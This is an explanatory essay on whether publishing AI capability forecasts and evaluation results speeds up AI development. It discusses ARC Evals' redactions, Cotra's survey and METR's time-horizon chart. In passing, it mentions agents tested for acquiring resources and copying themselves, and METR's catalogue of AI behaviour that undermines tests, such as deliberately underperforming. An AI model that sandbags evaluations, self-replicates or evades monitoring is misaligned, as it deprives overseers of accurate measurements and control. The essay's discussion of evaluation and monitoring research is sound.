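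Withholding the reasons can also fail because the forecast date is itself a clue. Another participant gave the example of the Space Shuttle. The United States justified it as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support this, so the Soviet Union assumed the shuttle had a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret purpose, Soviet engineers might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A respected researcher who suddenly moves his forecast from 2045 to 2032 and refuses to say why could lead others to search for his reasons in the same way.

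By 2021 people disagreed about whether public discussion of timelines still affected AI development. One participant believed that talk of short timelines had contributed to research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger. He thought OpenAI had built larger models partly because of this research, and that this had sped up progress by "a decent amount", but he still considered public discussion worthwhile. Another replied that if an AI executive hadn't decided to build larger models after seeing GPT-3, one more forum post wouldn't change that.

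The second participant thought that posting only a date on a forum was practically harmless, but he made an exception for a famous researcher or politician who announced in a major newspaper that a focused project could build AGI now. That exception matters more now that forecasters reach newspaper readers and a vice president.

### What ARC Evals held back

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tried a compromise in August 2023 with its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The group tested whether four simple agents could obtain resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks, but the tests couldn't rule out that agents in the near future would do much better.

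The published report left out the full transcripts of the agents' work and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses, so outsiders would learn what the agents could do without learning as much about how to improve them. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* says the group planned to share some of the missing material with AI laboratories and policymakers, and that researchers who test AI for safety could ask for access. The redactions therefore mainly kept the material from smaller developers and the public, even though the laboratories were best able to use it to build better agents.

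ARC Evals had a specific reason to be careful about what it published. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal in steps, said he was inspired by a published description of ARC Evals' earlier tests on GPT-4. This is unusually direct evidence that publishing information about AI capabilities can lead someone to extend them, but it doesn't show that progress was much faster. ARC Evals thought a similar program would soon have appeared anyway, because the developers of LangChain, another tool for building agents, had started independently before ARC Evals published anything.

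ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing everything would have reduced the risk from AI and that most stakeholders would have approved. It didn't publish everything because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public discussion. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the group should eventually share considerably more. He argued that secrecy isn't a safe default, because limiting what the public understands about AI could lead to a catastrophe.

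The redactions probably didn't delay a determined developer for long. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how someone wrote his own agent and reproduced the results without the missing details. Anyone who can do that can also watch the agent work and see where it fails.

METR now publishes much more. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave results on 77 tasks, and Kwa and colleagues released the code behind the figures in the time-horizon paper. METR's *Featured Research* also lists free software for testing agents at scale and a collection of examples of AI behaviour that undermines tests, such as deliberately underperforming. METR still keeps most of its test tasks private, but mainly to protect the tests.

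METR can't publish what a company won't release. In its 2026 study of Anthropic, METR's staff saw the reasoning behind the main estimate, but the public saw little of it. A private briefing like this can help a company or an official prepare without attracting investors. It is less useful for passing a law, because the official still has to persuade colleagues who haven't seen the evidence.

### Cotra's survey

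ARC Evals only guessed that most of the people concerned would approve of full publication. Shortly afterwards, Ajeya Cotra asked a similar group. She worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, because the results might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs. But she thought the benefits outweighed this, since measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and companies could tie their precautions to the results.

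Cotra wanted to avoid the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when several people can each take the same action alone and the others can't undo it. Even if most of them correctly judge that the action would do harm, the one who most overestimates its benefits may go ahead.

Suppose nine forecasters have all discovered the same thing, and publishing it would do harm. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. If each acts on their own judgement, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them publishes. If they vote and accept the majority's decision, the chance falls below 0.1%.

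Voting helps much less if the voters have all read the same misleading argument, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Giving each voter a veto makes it too easy to block a publication that would do good. If each of nine voters independently has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 61% chance that at least one will block it. ARC Evals came fairly close to giving its worried reviewers a veto when it held material back despite expecting most people to support publication.

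In September 2023, Cotra sent her survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, AI company staff and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive overall, one leaned negative and four had no idea.

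The respondents were less enthusiastic when Cotra asked for their first instinct. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Most said they had formed their own view instead of deferring to others, and 25 rated their independence at four or five out of five.

Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI systems can do, but he feared that tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do if a test found something dangerous. He preferred to work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities and on alternatives to the current way of building AI. A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, so his objection casts doubt on the benefits that Cotra and Christiano expected from measurement.

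Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought it depended on what the money paid for. Spending $5 million to train leading models on a large variety of games seemed bad to him because it would directly make them better agents, but he thought adapting existing models for less than $1 million was probably good.

A commenter criticised how Cotra had run the survey but took no position on the funding. Cotra was known to have a lot of influence over money for AI safety, she had chosen the respondents herself, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to disagree with her. The commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run it.

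This is a reasonable criticism. Cotra was also married to Christiano, who led ARC Evals' parent organisation, so she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money. The low response rate is a smaller problem, because 25 of the 47 people would still have been in favour even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed. But this calculation can't correct for a biased choice of respondents or for people who hid their doubts.

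The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the known wishes of people in her field, but it only weakly supports her view of the effects. It was about measurements of existing systems, so we can't infer from it whether the same people would have supported publishing a predicted date for AGI.

### Adding a warning

Forecasters who worry that a predicted date for advanced AI will excite investors can publish it with an account of the dangers. They hope readers will also learn why they should be careful, so that people working on AI safety respond more strongly. *AI 2027* took this approach, but readers can still accept its date and ignore its warning.

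METR has mostly presented its chart as a neutral measurement. Its researchers told the New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted, that they weren't hoping for any particular result and only wanted to find out what was happening in time for people to make good decisions. When the reporter asked about the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, they gave estimates from less than 1% to around 10% for the chance that one would start in 2026.

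*Measuring is not enough anymore*, by the researcher who regrets his METR task, argues for building a view about safety into the measurement. His example is a test of how easily people can monitor what an AI system is doing. Anyone who publishes such a test implicitly tells developers to make their systems easier to monitor. A reader replied that METR already gives opinions on safety. After testing GPT-5.1, for example, METR judged that, if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose little risk of the kinds it had studied.

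The researcher's proposal has an advantage over an added warning. Investors can quote a time horizon without the warning, but a company competing for a high monitoring score has to work on monitoring. The company might still raise its score without making its models easier to monitor. An official could also learn little from such a score about when powerful AI will arrive, so it can't replace a capability forecast.

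An explicit warning may also make readers trust forecasters' numbers less, if it leads them to think the forecasters want to slow AI down. Some of the people METR hopes to inform are already suspicious of claims that AGI is near.

### Forecasts with conditions

In the AXRP interview, METR's David Rein said that METR would love to make good forecasts but finds it very hard. A new way of building AI could change the trend, and companies might become unable to afford ever larger data centres. He sees the time-horizon trend as something like an economic model, because it reflects competing companies spending more and more. A forecast that simply extends the trend therefore assumes that their spending will keep growing.

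A conditional forecast gives probabilities under stated assumptions. For example, it might give a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 if investment keeps growing at its present rate, and by 2038 if governments limit the largest training runs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters show how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

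Conditional forecasts are meant to change how governments respond by showing them what a policy could achieve. They also remove one difficulty in finding the self-consistent date, because the forecaster no longer has to guess which policy governments will adopt after reading the forecast.

But they are easy to misread, because governments may adopt a policy precisely when they think AGI is close. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is technically near or far, and that a treaty would make it less likely by 2035 in both cases:

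| | Chance governments sign a treaty | AGI by 2035 with a treaty | AGI by 2035 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| AGI is far | 10% | 5% | 10% |

If governments signed a treaty regardless of how near AGI was, the chance of AGI by 2035 would be 32.5%, compared with 45% if they never signed. But governments mostly sign when AGI is already near, so a forecaster who compares futures with and without a treaty gets 53% with one and 28% without. This makes the treaty seem to bring AGI closer. An official needs the first pair of numbers, and a forecaster who doesn't say which pair he is giving could turn people against a policy that works.

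Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If a forecast assumes that governments will sign a treaty and they don't, nobody finds out whether it was right. Capability actors can also use these forecasts. For example, a forecast that AGI will come three years sooner if the United States doubles its electricity supply helps safety actors decide what to monitor, but it could also lead a government that wants AGI quickly to build more power plants.

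RAND's report also recommends triggers, which don't require anyone to agree on a date. A government could decide now to review its plans once AI does more than half of AI research or can finish software projects that take people several weeks. A trigger gives investors less to get excited about than a forecast of AGI in 2032. But some preparations take years, and Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make the most important decisions before they have the evidence.

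### Do caveats survive retelling?

Most of these choices assume that readers will receive roughly what the forecaster wrote. In an article about its study of software developers, METR (2025) said it tried to prevent predictable misunderstandings without distorting results to fit its own views, and called this a tricky balance.

METR's chart shows how difficult this is. In its January 2026 note, METR lists more than ten limitations that people often overlook. One is that AI systems' horizons depend on the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Another is that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because a system that fails less often may make mistakes that take longer to fix.

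The success rate is especially easy to leave out when describing the chart. The New York Times article describes the chart as showing the length of task that an AI agent can complete "reliably", but the main trend is for tasks that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate are about one-fifth as long. With a doubling time of seven months, AI systems would therefore reach any given length of task about 16 months later at 80% than at 50%. METR says it would need far more and better tasks to calculate a horizon at 99%.

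Sequoia also wrote about agents working "reliably", but it seems to have made some allowance for the gap between reliable work and a 50% success rate. Its 30-minute starting point was well below METR's 50% horizon for the best models at the time.

Other caveats do reach readers. The New York Times article explains that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote an article about misunderstandings of the chart after talking to METR's staff. But only his paying subscribers can read the full list of corrections, while the chart is free.

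Forecasters bear some of the responsibility. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* credits METR with admitting that its tasks are unrealistic, but argues that METR was less open about having timed a small, biased sample of people. The *AI 2027* team admitted that a graph it had shared on social media didn't closely represent what its model usually predicted. One member had hesitated to add a prominent note that the model relied on intuitive guesses, because he feared outsiders would dismiss it as useless. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning.

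A forecaster can make a caveat harder to omit by building it into the main number. If METR had made the 80% horizon its main result, a journalist who wrote "reliably" would have been much closer to the truth. METR had a technical reason not to. It calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same simple curve, so the 80% figure isn't fully independent, and better performance on the hardest tasks can even lower it.
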